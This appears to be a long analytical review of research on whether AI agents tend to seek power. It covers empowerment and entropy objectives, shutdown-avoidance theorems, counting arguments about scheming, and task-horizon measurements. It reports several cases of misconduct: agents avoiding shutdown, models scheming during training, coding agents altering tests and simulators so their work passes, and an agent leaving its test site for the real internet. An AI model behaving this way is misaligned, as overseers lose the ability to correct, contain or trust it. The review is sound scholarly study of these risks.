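In another experiment, the agent could use a lever to open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. With β = 0, the fence was open about half the time, because the agent valued only being able to use the lever. With β = 1, the agent left the fence open nearly all the time. It gained from the randomness of the pet's movements and would have gained just as much from a machine that moved at random, though Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this behavior a basic form of altruism.

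The same preference appears with a standard learning algorithm. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with soft actor-critic, a widely used method that includes an entropy bonus, and set every other reward to zero. An episode ended if the robot fell or rose too high. The robot learned to keep its balance and walk around, sometimes jumping and spinning, although it got no specific reward for walking.

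### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of n actions and the state the agent ends up in:

empowerment(s) = max over ways of choosing the actions of [H(final state) − H(final state, given the actions)].

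H is entropy, and both terms depend on the starting state s. The whole expression is Shannon's channel capacity, with the agent's actions as the message and the final state as the signal received. The first term is large if the agent can reach many different states. Subtracting the second removes the variation that remains once we know the agent's actions, so coin tosses the agent can't influence add nothing.

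If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different final states the agent can reach, however many action sequences lead to each. In the accounts with screens, if the final state records only how many 1s have appeared, empowerment over 50 steps is 5.7 bits for the full account and 4.7 for the restricted one. Both figures grow only logarithmically with the horizon. If the final state records the whole sequence of screens, empowerment grows at each account's entropy rate.

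Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, computed empowerment over three steps for a simulated taxi. The taxi moved around a 5 × 5 grid, with a 20% chance of a random move instead of the intended move, and could pick up and drop off a passenger. In the cases they plotted, empowerment ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, equivalent to about 5 to 16 reliably distinct results. It was generally high in the centre and low in the corners. It also rose near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the taxi, near the destination. A taxi driver would need to reach these places, though the calculation included no reward for transporting anyone.

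An agent that seeks empowerment goes where it could do many things, but it need not do them. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that in the four-room grid, an agent maximising five-step empowerment moved back and forth between the middle of a room and a food source, while the occupancy agent travelled through all the rooms. The empowerment agent is closer to the usual idea of accumulating power for later, except that it has no later goal to use the power for.

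### Noise and ineffective actions

These measures would give a stopped agent different scores. Suppose the agent has 50 steps left and no discounting. In one case, it has only one action and sits next to a machine that tosses a coin at every step. In the other, there is no machine, but the agent can press either of two buttons that do nothing.

| What the agent maximises | Coin-tossing machine, bits | Two dead buttons, bits |
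|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | 0 | 50 |
| Reference-policy penalty, no constraint | 0 | 0 |
| Causal path entropy | 50 | 0 |
| Maximum occupancy | 50 × β | 50 × α |
| Empowerment | 0 | 0 |

The scores are for a state that records the coin tosses but not the button presses. If it recorded the presses, causal path entropy and empowerment could also reach 50 bits for the dead buttons. Empowerment comes closest to measuring influence over the world, but it still depends on what counts as a different state.

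Empowerment also takes a lot of computation, because the standard algorithm considers every action sequence separately and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Mohamed and Rezende reduce the computation by training neural networks to estimate a lower bound. The entropy bonus and maximum occupancy avoid the problem because an agent can compute each state's value from the values of the states that follow it.

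Empowerment's computational demands affected a recent comparison. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) placed agents in a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. An agent had to visit a source to find out whether it had food. The empowerment agent looked five steps ahead, too few to take both sources into account, and stayed near one of them. With five actions available, looking five steps ahead means evaluating 3,125 action sequences from each state, and looking ten steps ahead means evaluating nearly 10 million. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote thought the longer horizon required too much computation to test.

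They also tested active inference, in which an agent seeks states it prefers and observations that reduce its uncertainty. The most deterministic version survived longest but stayed near one food source. Another version acted about as randomly as the occupancy agent and survived for a similar time, but it travelled between the two food sources 3.8 times per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the occupancy agent. Two agents can therefore make about equally random choices and still differ greatly in how many of their possible futures they explore.

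## Do counts over possible goals predict what a trained agent does?

A count over goals predicts a trained agent's behaviour only if training is about as likely to produce any one of those goals as any other. An agent trained purely on an entropy bonus needs no such premise, because its objective already makes it choose actions in proportion to the futures they leave. For other agents, someone has to show that what most possible goals favour is also what training tends to produce. Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for optimal agents and left agents that learn to future work. Two later papers try to fill the gap, while critics doubt that counting can fill it. (Numbers without a named source are again original calculations.)

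### Agents that are easy to redirect

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They treat any way of making decisions as a function. It takes in some parameters, such as a reward function, and gives the probability that the agent ends up with an outcome from set A or from set B. The function is n-retargetable from A to B if there are n rearrangements of the parameters that meet three conditions:

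- Whenever the agent favours A, each rearrangement makes it favour B.
- The rearranged parameters are among those under consideration.
- Different rearrangements never produce the same parameters, even from different starting points.

Therefore, for any parameters, at least n times as many of the permitted rearrangements favour B as favour A. The proof uses the swapping argument behind Turner's scaling law, but this version doesn't depend on why the agent favours one set.

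In their simplest example, Pac-Man can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Suppose these are worth 10, 5 and 0, and Pac-Man chooses the most valuable outcome. Swapping the ghost's value with either fruit's sends Pac-Man to that fruit instead. Of the six ways to assign the three values, two lead to the ghost and four to a fruit. The proportions are the same if Pac-Man accepts any outcome worth at least 8. But if Pac-Man walks into the ghost whatever the values are, the function is not retargetable and the theorem does not apply.

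A training process can be retargetable too. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player collects items from a series of dangerous rooms. An early deep-learning method called DQN could not get out of the first room, so no choice of rewards for the items could train it to leave. In this sense, it was not retargetable. A better method might be able to explore the next three rooms. If a key in the first room is worth more than a sword further on, the agent it trains takes the key and stays. Swapping the two rewards makes the trained agent leave for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, because a method is impressive partly because it can train an agent to do many different things.

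The result depends on what the parameters control. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and four are fatal. If training can redirect the agent's first move but without regard to what follows, most parameters lead to a fatal move. If training can redirect the agent towards many different later outcomes, most parameters lead to the one safe move, because all those outcomes require survival. Turner and Tadepalli regard the first kind of retargetability, over actions, as less worrying but also less useful.

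This applies to a real agent only if changing the rewards changes the long-run outcomes the agent pursues. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that it does, by analogy with how changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. We also need a reason to expect the reward functions developers use to behave like most reward functions. A developer who wanted Pac-Man to meet the ghost would pick one of the two assignments that lead there. The majority result predicts an agent's behavior only if developers can't tell which outcomes a reward function leads to, or can't avoid the reward functions they don't want.

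### A shutdown choice that training did not cover

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) count only the goals in the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals, chosen uniformly at random.

The agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. Rewards are never negative, and the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. Other states are recurrent, meaning the agent can keep returning to them. The agent must be patient enough that its discounted visits to such a state add up to more than one.

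If shutting down is optimal under some goal, its one-time reward must be larger than the reward for each recurrent state, which the agent could collect repeatedly. Swapping the shutdown reward with that of any recurrent state makes that state better than shutdown. The new goal still fits the training data, because neither state appeared there. With n recurrent states there are n such swaps, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals.

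In the three-account example, each account has one state for each option, so there are four recurrent states. If the agent enters an account in the state for option 0, all four recurrent states meet the patience condition when the discount factor is above 0.618. At least four fifths of the goals then favour avoiding the stop. This guarantee depends on the number of states, not the number of trajectories, so it doesn't grow exponentially with the horizon.

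The assumption about negative rewards matters a lot. If rewards range from −1 to 0 and the discount factor is 0.99, shutting down is best for about 99% of goals in the same example, because the agent receives one penalty instead of one at every step. Per-step penalties are common in reinforcement learning, as in the fenced-cliff task. The sign would not matter if the agent stayed in the shutdown state and received its reward forever.

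The uniform draw is harder to defend. Krakovna and Kramar illustrate their goal set with CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Getting the coin and reaching the end were both compatible with the training rewards, and the agent learned the wrong goal. But if the rewards for unseen states were a uniform draw, the agent would have had no particular reason to run to the end of a new level either. Its mistake was systematic, so training must have made some compatible goals more likely than others.

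### What reward does during training

In a May 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, Turner calls the post practically irrelevant to alignment. He objects to an earlier step in the argument, where the theorems treat a reward function as what the agent wants. In practice, reward is usually used to calculate adjustments to a neural network that make some actions more likely. The trained network need not represent the reward at all, and may not pursue it in situations that training didn't cover. Rearranging the rewards in a theorem about optimal agents is therefore not the same as rearranging the goals that training might produce.

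Suppose an agent never opens the full account during training. Even a very large reward for opening it would not affect the network, because the agent never receives that reward. An optimal agent with the same reward function would open the account immediately.

The objection applies less to Turner's work with Tadepalli, which the note describes as treating reward more realistically. In that work, the reward function is an input to training, and training produces the policy. The mathematics of retargetability still holds, but whether a given training process is retargetable is an empirical question.

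### Values that could easily have been different

Apart from the Dreamland example, Thorstad makes two objections to applying the theorems to trained agents. One is "premise shifting". The case for catastrophe depends on agents that would permanently disempower humanity, but Turner and colleagues' theorems are about avoiding shutdown. Thorstad thinks shutdown avoidance matters mainly later in the argument, to explain why people couldn't simply switch off an agent already trying to disempower them.

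The theorems do not assume that the agent has harmful goals. They apply equally to an agent that wants to save whales, because it can't save them once it is switched off. But Thorstad is right that a large gap remains. An agent could seek power in Turner and colleagues' sense in order to benefit humanity. As Gallow argued, an agent that wants to keep its options open may also lose some by disempowering people, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

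Thorstad's other objection is that permutations of an agent's values are "motivationally inert", because the agent acts only on the values it has. The most natural way to make the permutations relevant is to say that the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad tests this on a person who can either help an old lady across the street, which they value at 1, or rob her, which they value at −100. Swapping the two values would make the person a robber, but it doesn't follow that they could easily have been one.

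If we add blackmail and murder to the list, there are 24 ways to assign four different values to the four outcomes, and 18 of them make a crime the best choice. The share of permutations that favour crime has risen from a half to three quarters, but nobody has become more likely to commit a crime. That likelihood depends on how people acquire their values, which the count leaves out.

This shows that counting permutations is not enough to predict what a trained agent does, but it doesn't show that training reliably gives AI systems good values. Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent with imperfect training data to learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. That is a prediction about training, and the analogy with human upbringing can't establish it.

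### The same argument for overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that a count of this kind would also have predicted that deep learning doesn't work. They are criticizing an argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training in order to pursue some other goal later. Carlsmith's report on scheming observed that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, while a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals. In that sense there are more possible schemers, so we might expect training to produce one.

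Belrose and Pope replace schemers in the counting argument with neural networks that memorise their training data. A network that generalises must answer new questions correctly, while one that only memorises can answer them in any way, so there are vastly more ways to memorise than to generalise.

They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every problem has about 430 million digits. Fixing the 992 training answers removes only about 4,300 of those digits. Almost none of the remaining assignments get even half of the other problems right, yet trained networks learn to add.

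Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained image classifiers to do well on their training data and badly on everything else. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but classified less than 53% of new examples correctly, where guessing would give 50%. A normally trained network with parameter values close to theirs reached 98.5%. Normal training therefore avoids many bad solutions that it could in principle have found.

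Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no known reason to favour one. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a post from May 2026, gives a standard example, Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw a random chord across a circle. The probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint. Without knowing how the chord is drawn, we have no reason to prefer one of these answers.

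Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he finds a weaker, "hazy" version of the counting argument more convincing. In this version, if a model could become a schemer in many ways and still get high reward, scheming deserves substantial probability until someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope replied that an equally hazy argument leads to the false conclusion that models overfit. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

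### Weighting the count

The best reply is that Belrose and Pope refuted only a uniform count over behaviours. Training adjusts a network's parameters, and many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. Defenders of counting arguments point out in the essay's comments that simple behaviours correspond to more settings, so a count of settings predicts that networks will generalise.

A simplified model of training on addition picks a computer program at random and keeps it only if it gets all 992 examples right. Each extra bit needed to specify a program halves its probability of being picked. A program that adds always passes, while one that looks up its answers in a table of random numbers passes with a probability of about 1 in 2¹⁴¹⁷³. Training is therefore more likely to produce the program that adds, unless that program takes about 14,200 more bits to specify than the lookup program.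 The number of possible tables doesn't affect this, because the tables share a fixed amount of probability.

One commenter argues that scheming differs from memorising at this point. Suppose a program contains a capable planner and a slot for its goal, filled with random bits. If the planner understands that it is in training and that it would lose the chance to pursue its goal if it answered wrongly, it will answer correctly whatever the goal is. The training examples eliminate random tables but not random goals. The count over goals therefore still holds after the weighting, and most of those goals would not be what the developers wanted.

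The same commenter concedes that counting is negligible evidence if this kind of scheming is impossible for other reasons. Randomly initialised networks can't do it, and deception also requires extra computation, because the system must track both the truth and its story. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce a separate goal slot. A system that can pursue any goal must carry information that is useless for its current one, so a network specialised for its task is usually more efficient. In their view, goals are descriptions of patterns in behaviour, and a network learns the behaviour first.

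CoinRun is a small test of these views. According to another commenter, moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to make the agent go for the coin. Countless stranger policies would also have fit those episodes, but they would have been more complicated. This is good evidence against a uniform count but weaker evidence about schemers, since the CoinRun agent was far too simple to plan around its own training.

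A general formula separates what the count contributes from what training contributes. Let N_A and N_B be the numbers of goals that favour A and B, and let w_A and w_B be the average probability that training gives each goal in the two groups. Then

log₂(odds of B over A) = log₂(N_B/N_A) + log₂(w_B/w_A).

A uniform count assumes that the last term is zero. With one goal for each 50-step sequence, the count favors the full account over the restricted one by 15.1 bits, and each further step adds about 0.306 bits. If training set the probability of each sequence separately, it would have to offset more bits as the horizon grew. This isn't necessary if the agent learns rules. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the agent learns to keep whatever account its operators assign, and they have assigned the restricted one. Then the chance that it opens the full account is at most 10% at any horizon.

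Simplicity alone doesn't determine whether the weighting over goals favours power-seeking, because the extra bits needed to specify each permutation can cancel the advantage of having many permutations. Training could also favour power-seeking directly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with misaligned goals would behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would earn high reward, and training would strengthen the goals behind its good behaviour. After deployment, it would seek power more openly. This argument can hold even if most possible goals don't lead to power-seeking, provided the system has misaligned goals early enough in training and can tell when supervision matters.

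The post *counting arguments in ai safety* reaches a similar conclusion. It responds to a critic who argued that, of all the parameter settings of a gigantic network that would yield a superintelligence, only a vanishing fraction would yield a friendly one. The reply is that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishing fraction would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. According to the post, counts still give some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers actually train systems. We don't yet know how easily training can select for AI systems that leave people unharmed.

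### How much information would a safe objective need?

If training has to outweigh the count, how much information must it supply? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a lower bound under strong assumptions in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study "consequentialist" objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent reached them. The designer's true preferences give each outcome a reward between −1 and 1. The agent knows exactly how its environment works but has only a proxy for these preferences, fixed in advance, which it maximises.

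They define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A robot that acts without any information about its environment or its designer's wishes will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward function might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V, which lies between these two levels. Let q be the average true reward from maximising an uninformed objective, plus half its standard deviation. The main theorem is

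information in the proxy about the true preferences ≥ (1/p) × D(V, q).

D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V and q. It is large when random objectives almost never lead to acceptable outcomes. The other quantity, p, measures attainability. Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these averages.

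Marklund and colleagues explain the bound with a simplified case. Suppose one outcome in a million is safe, and all outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in that group. Since the designer doesn't know which group it will be, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in every group. Picking out a safe outcome in each group takes about 20 bits, so the proxy needs about 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes.

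That is a modest amount of data, and Marklund and colleagues expect far more for real systems. In their main example, a coding agent maintains software for an electricity grid, and its proxy rewards it for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages happen because protective systems shut equipment down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that the code still passes its tests. This could cause a catastrophic blackout. The designer could forbid this trick once someone noticed it, but there are too many others to list in advance.

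An outcome here is the record of everything the agent will observe. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need contingency plans covering millions or billions of outcomes. But specifying one outcome in full can take much more information than finding some safe outcome. Suppose the outcomes are the full account's sequences, and the safe ones never use option 1 twice in a row. Over 50 steps, specifying a particular sequence takes 50 bits, but narrowing the set to the safe ones takes only 15.1 bits.

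The main theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is bad doesn't help predict whether another is. This excludes short rules such as "Never use option 1 twice in a row." That rule separates 33 billion safe sequences from more than a quadrillion others, and its wording stays the same at any horizon. People can teach such a rule with examples because the outcomes it forbids have something in common.

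Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem for outcomes that fall into known clusters, with rewards that are the same within a cluster and independent between clusters. They argue that the required information would still be enormous, because a cluster may be as hard to attain as a single outcome. Their argument holds if the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable. If each outcome instead had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, a cluster of ten million would almost certainly contain an attainable one, and the factor 1/p would fall from a million to about one. So the bound depends heavily on how well an agent can generalise from the preferences it has learned, which is also the main point on which Belrose and Pope disagree with their critics.

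Limiting the agent can help even when the proxy contains little information. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy with any positive amount of information outperforms uninformed behaviour, provided a strong enough penalty keeps the agent close to an uninformed policy. They also suggest that developers update the objective as the agent works, so the objective does not have to cover every case from the start.

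Marklund and colleagues' theorems concern agents that explicitly maximise a fixed objective. Developers typically stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a model would behave as if it were maximising something. Turner's note identified the same gap between reward functions and the goals of trained networks.

### Evidence from trained models

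Thorstad's evidence about recent language models is a conversation with GPT-4o. Thorstad asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When Thorstad asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. The stated goal left out much of what people care about, and the refusal evidently took account of that. This counts against the idea that developers must write down every human value, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a model would do during a long task with real tools.

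Evidence from how models behave is less reassuring. Marklund and colleagues compare their altered simulator to recent reports of coding agents that modify unit tests, the small automatic checks on a program, to improve their benchmark scores. They cite *ImpossibleBench*, a 2026 paper by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini on how readily language models exploit test cases. This behaviour fits the claim that capable agents find ways to score well that their designers did not intend. It also shows that broad training on human text does not reliably prevent it.

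However, tampering with tests does not support counting all possible goals as equally likely, because a goal drawn at random would almost never have anything to do with passing tests. These agents are pursuing something close to what their developers measure, which suggests that training mostly produces goals near the intended one but not identical to it. The tampering also does not show that a model has an unrelated long-term goal and is playing along to protect it, because the pursuit of a higher score is enough to explain it.

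## Do long agent tasks contain such actions, and what have agents done with them?

Some do. An agent working on software can undo most of its steps, because it can rewrite a file or run a program again, but it can't take back a message or recover the time it has spent. Agents have also gained access that nobody meant them to have. In the best-documented case they seemed to want it mainly to pass the tests they were taking, which is a narrower motive than the general pull towards options that counting arguments predict. (Once more, numbers without a named source are original calculations.)

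### How long the tasks are

The usual measure of task length for AI agents is the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and times them. It then runs an agent six times on each task, fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

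In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models could finish was doubling about every 3.6 months.

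A time horizon measures human working time, whereas the horizon used for counting futures is the number of steps the agent takes. The two can differ a lot. METR notes that agents often take fewer actions than people do, since they can write a program in one go and have less to look up. METR also excludes tasks that anyone could split into independent pieces, so it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. The steps of such a task depend on one another, but a programmer can usually reverse a bad fix.

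Measurements on the longest tasks are the least certain. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people's times would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

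A program can check the answers to most of these tasks, so it is clear which continuations are viable. Many real tasks have no such check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although recent models came closer than those of a year earlier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) also reports much shorter time horizons for two developers' own research work than estimates based on METR's results. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

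### Success narrows the set

Suppose an agent can issue any of 1,000 commands at each step, and only two of them keep the task on course. The number of possible sequences grows by about 10 bits per step, while the number of viable continuations grows by only 1 bit. An agent choosing at random would have a 0.2% chance of staying on course at each step, while a well-trained agent might have a 99% chance. Neither the growth rate nor the agent's reliability can be worked out from the other, because the growth rate is a property of the task.

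If every mistake is fatal, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will fail in half of its runs by step 69 and in 87% by step 200. It may have exponentially many viable continuations and still be likely to make a fatal mistake.

Many of the viable continuations also lead to the same outcome. Two programs that differ only in their variable names pass the same tests, as do many programs that work quite differently. When a goal is pass-or-fail, having more of these paths helps only if the agent might be unable to find one without them.

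An unreliable agent has a reason to avoid detours. With a 1% chance of failure at every step, a 20-step detour to obtain extra permissions ends 18% of runs before the agent can use them. If the permissions don't make the remaining steps safer, the detour improves the chance of finishing only if it saves more than 20 later steps. More reliable agents can take longer detours at the same risk, though they may also need them less.

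### Is the risk of failure constant?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that a simple model could explain METR's results. If a task is a series of parts and the agent must get through all of them, and if the chance of failure is the same for each minute of human work, the probability of success is

P(success) = 2^(−t/h),

where t is the time a person would need and h is the 50% time horizon. This is the same formula as for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. For a model with a time horizon of 40 hours, or about a work week, it predicts 80% success on tasks of 12.9 hours, 90% on tasks of 6.1 hours and 99% on tasks of only 35 minutes.

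METR's repeated runs can be used to test the strictest version, in which every task carries the same risk per minute. GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had faced the same constant risk, all six runs would have given the same result on only 3% to 7% of tasks, not about two thirds. So the risk varies greatly between tasks that take people about the same time. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and the proportions may differ for newer models.

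Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For the models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose roughly as METR's method assumes. The similar difficulty of 2-minute and 30-minute tasks is also hard to reconcile with a constant risk of failure per minute. Under a constant risk, an agent that succeeds on 90% of 3-minute tasks should succeed on only 35% of 30-minute tasks, because it faces the same risk ten times over.

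The choice of formula matters most for tasks much longer than an agent's time horizon. On a task ten times as long as the horizon, the constant-risk formula gives a success rate of 0.1%. A logistic curve in the logarithm of time, the kind METR fits, gives 9% if its slope is set so that the agent succeeds on 80% of tasks a quarter as long as the horizon. The two formulas differ much less on short tasks, so success rates on those tasks are weak evidence about which formula is right.

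The pattern in METR's repeated runs also limits how much an agent can gain by trying again, because restarting restores its original options but doesn't give it abilities it lacks. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of six would succeed 98% of the time. If the agent instead always fails a third of tasks, always completes another third, and has a 50% chance per run on the rest, that falls to about 66%.

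### Undo and checkpoints

An undo function adds an arrow to the graph from a damaged state back to an earlier one. The agent can then leave states that would otherwise have been dead ends, and by the delay bound, the mistake reduces the number of continuations by at most a fixed factor. A checkpoint does the same for a whole stretch of work, because the agent can return to a saved copy.

The effect on success can be large. An agent with 99% reliability per step finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time if every mistake is final. If it instead saves its work every ten steps, checks it, and goes back to the previous save when anything has gone wrong, it always finishes eventually. This takes about 111 steps on average, compared with about 273 if it can only restart from the beginning.

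Restoring a saved copy works only if the agent notices the mistake and the copy includes whatever was damaged. A copy of the agent's computer doesn't include a customer's inbox, a payment to a supplier or a public web page. If one mistake in ten can't be undone this way, half of all runs still fail within about 693 steps, not counting the steps spent on repairs. That is ten times as many steps as without undo, but long tasks are still unsafe.

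Limited resources, like deadlines, make a reversible task irreversible. METR's agents work under token and time limits, and every return to a checkpoint uses up some of both. A mistake that takes ten steps to repair matters little early in a run, but the agent can't repair it with fewer than ten steps left.

For an agent with a definite task, a permanent mistake usually leaves no viable continuations, rather than a set of continuations that grows more slowly. Choosing between the full and restricted accounts is different, because the agent can keep working with either. The closest equivalents in real tasks are decisions about permissions, money, computing resources and how long the agent may run. Even these are often reversible, since an agent that goes without a permission today can ask for it tomorrow.

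### Measuring an agent's influence from its transcripts

Nobody could list every state of the web or of a large software project, so we can't use the matrix method on such tasks. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, instead estimate an agent's influence from records of what it did. They work with a version of empowerment, the measure of how much information an agent's actions carry about later states. The original measure uses whichever way of choosing actions would give the most information. Song and colleagues use the agent's actual choices, and call the result effective empowerment. It is the average, over the states the agent visits, of

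log [P(later state | current state, action) / P(later state | current state)].

The later state is a random number of steps ahead, and nearer steps are more likely. The score is high if knowing the agent's action makes it much easier to predict where the agent will be.

The logarithm above is hard to estimate on the web because states are long pieces of text, and different wordings can describe the same state. The method first uses a language model to turn each observation and action into a short list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then trains neural networks to distinguish the observation that came later in a run from observations taken from other runs. The networks do this once with the action as an input and once without it. The difference between the two sets of scores estimates the logarithm. The method doesn't use the agent's goal or reward at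 any step.

Song and colleagues tested the estimator in two text-based games where they could also calculate the answer directly. In one, the agent had to get past boxes in a small grid. The other was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves discs between three rods. The estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the direct calculation, where 1 would mean the same order. When the same state could appear in several wordings, the direct calculation treated each wording as a separate state, and its typical error in the grid was 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 bits for the estimator.

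### Why this is not an entropy rate

An agent that has the full account but always picks option 0 has an effective empowerment of zero, because that measure depends on what the agent does, and its action never varies. This doesn't lower the entropy rate, which depends on all the continuations open to the agent, including those it never takes.

The score also concerns one action at a time. It can't exceed that action's randomness, so it doesn't accumulate over the steps ahead. It equals the randomness per step of the agent's behaviour in one case, when the results of actions are certain and the state records everything the agent has done. For the coin-tossing agent in the restricted account, this rate is 0.667 bits, below the account's entropy rate of 0.694.

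The Tower of Hanoi, one of Song and colleagues' tests, shows the difference. With four discs there are 81 configurations, and a player can reverse every move, so the graph is strongly connected. All configurations therefore have the same entropy rate, between 1.57 and 1.59 bits per move. A configuration with all the discs on one rod allows two moves, and the others allow three. In the long run, a player at a stacked configuration has about a third fewer continuations than one at a neighbouring configuration. The effective empowerment of Song and colleagues' agents was also lower when the discs were stacked, so it reflects a temporary lack of options that has no effect on the entropy rate.

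Changing the agent changes the score even if the task stays the same. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, the score fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, although the graph, and therefore the entropy rate, had not changed. The score could therefore measure an agent's ability, as Song and colleagues propose, but it is less suitable for measuring how many futures a position leaves open.

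Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect effective empowerment to be associated with high reward. They assume, as some counting arguments do, that rewards are spread evenly over states. They also assume that an agent's position in the distant future doesn't depend on where it starts or what it does now, which rules out choices with permanent effects. We therefore can't use the theory to predict whether the score would reveal an action that changes the growth rate.

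### Web and customer-service tasks

The main test used WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites. Song and colleagues ran four models on four sites: GitLab, Reddit, a shop, and the shop's administration pages. They compared effective empowerment with discounted reward, which gives less credit for success that takes more steps. The two had no relationship on the shop, but their rank correlations on the other three sites were between 0.83 and 0.94. The shop may have differed because its tasks required reasoning about prices, which depends little on being able to reach more pages.

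Each of these high correlations is based on only four models, and pooling the sites into 16 model-site combinations gives a correlation of 0.39. Discounting also affects the result. GPT-4o had the highest effective empowerment on every site, but of the three models with published counts, it completed the most tasks only on GitLab. On Reddit, o3 completed 18 of 105 tasks and scored 0.39 bits, while GPT-4o completed 15 of 106 and scored 0.71 bits. GPT-4o needed fewer steps when it succeeded. The score seems to reflect how directly an agent reaches a state more than how often it completes its task.

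A fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, did poorly on Reddit, but its score was close to those of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 40% of its runs, it left the test site for the real internet, including the real Reddit. The pages it reached there were varied and depended on its actions, so it had more influence over what it would see next. This raised its score, but none of the pages helped with the task.

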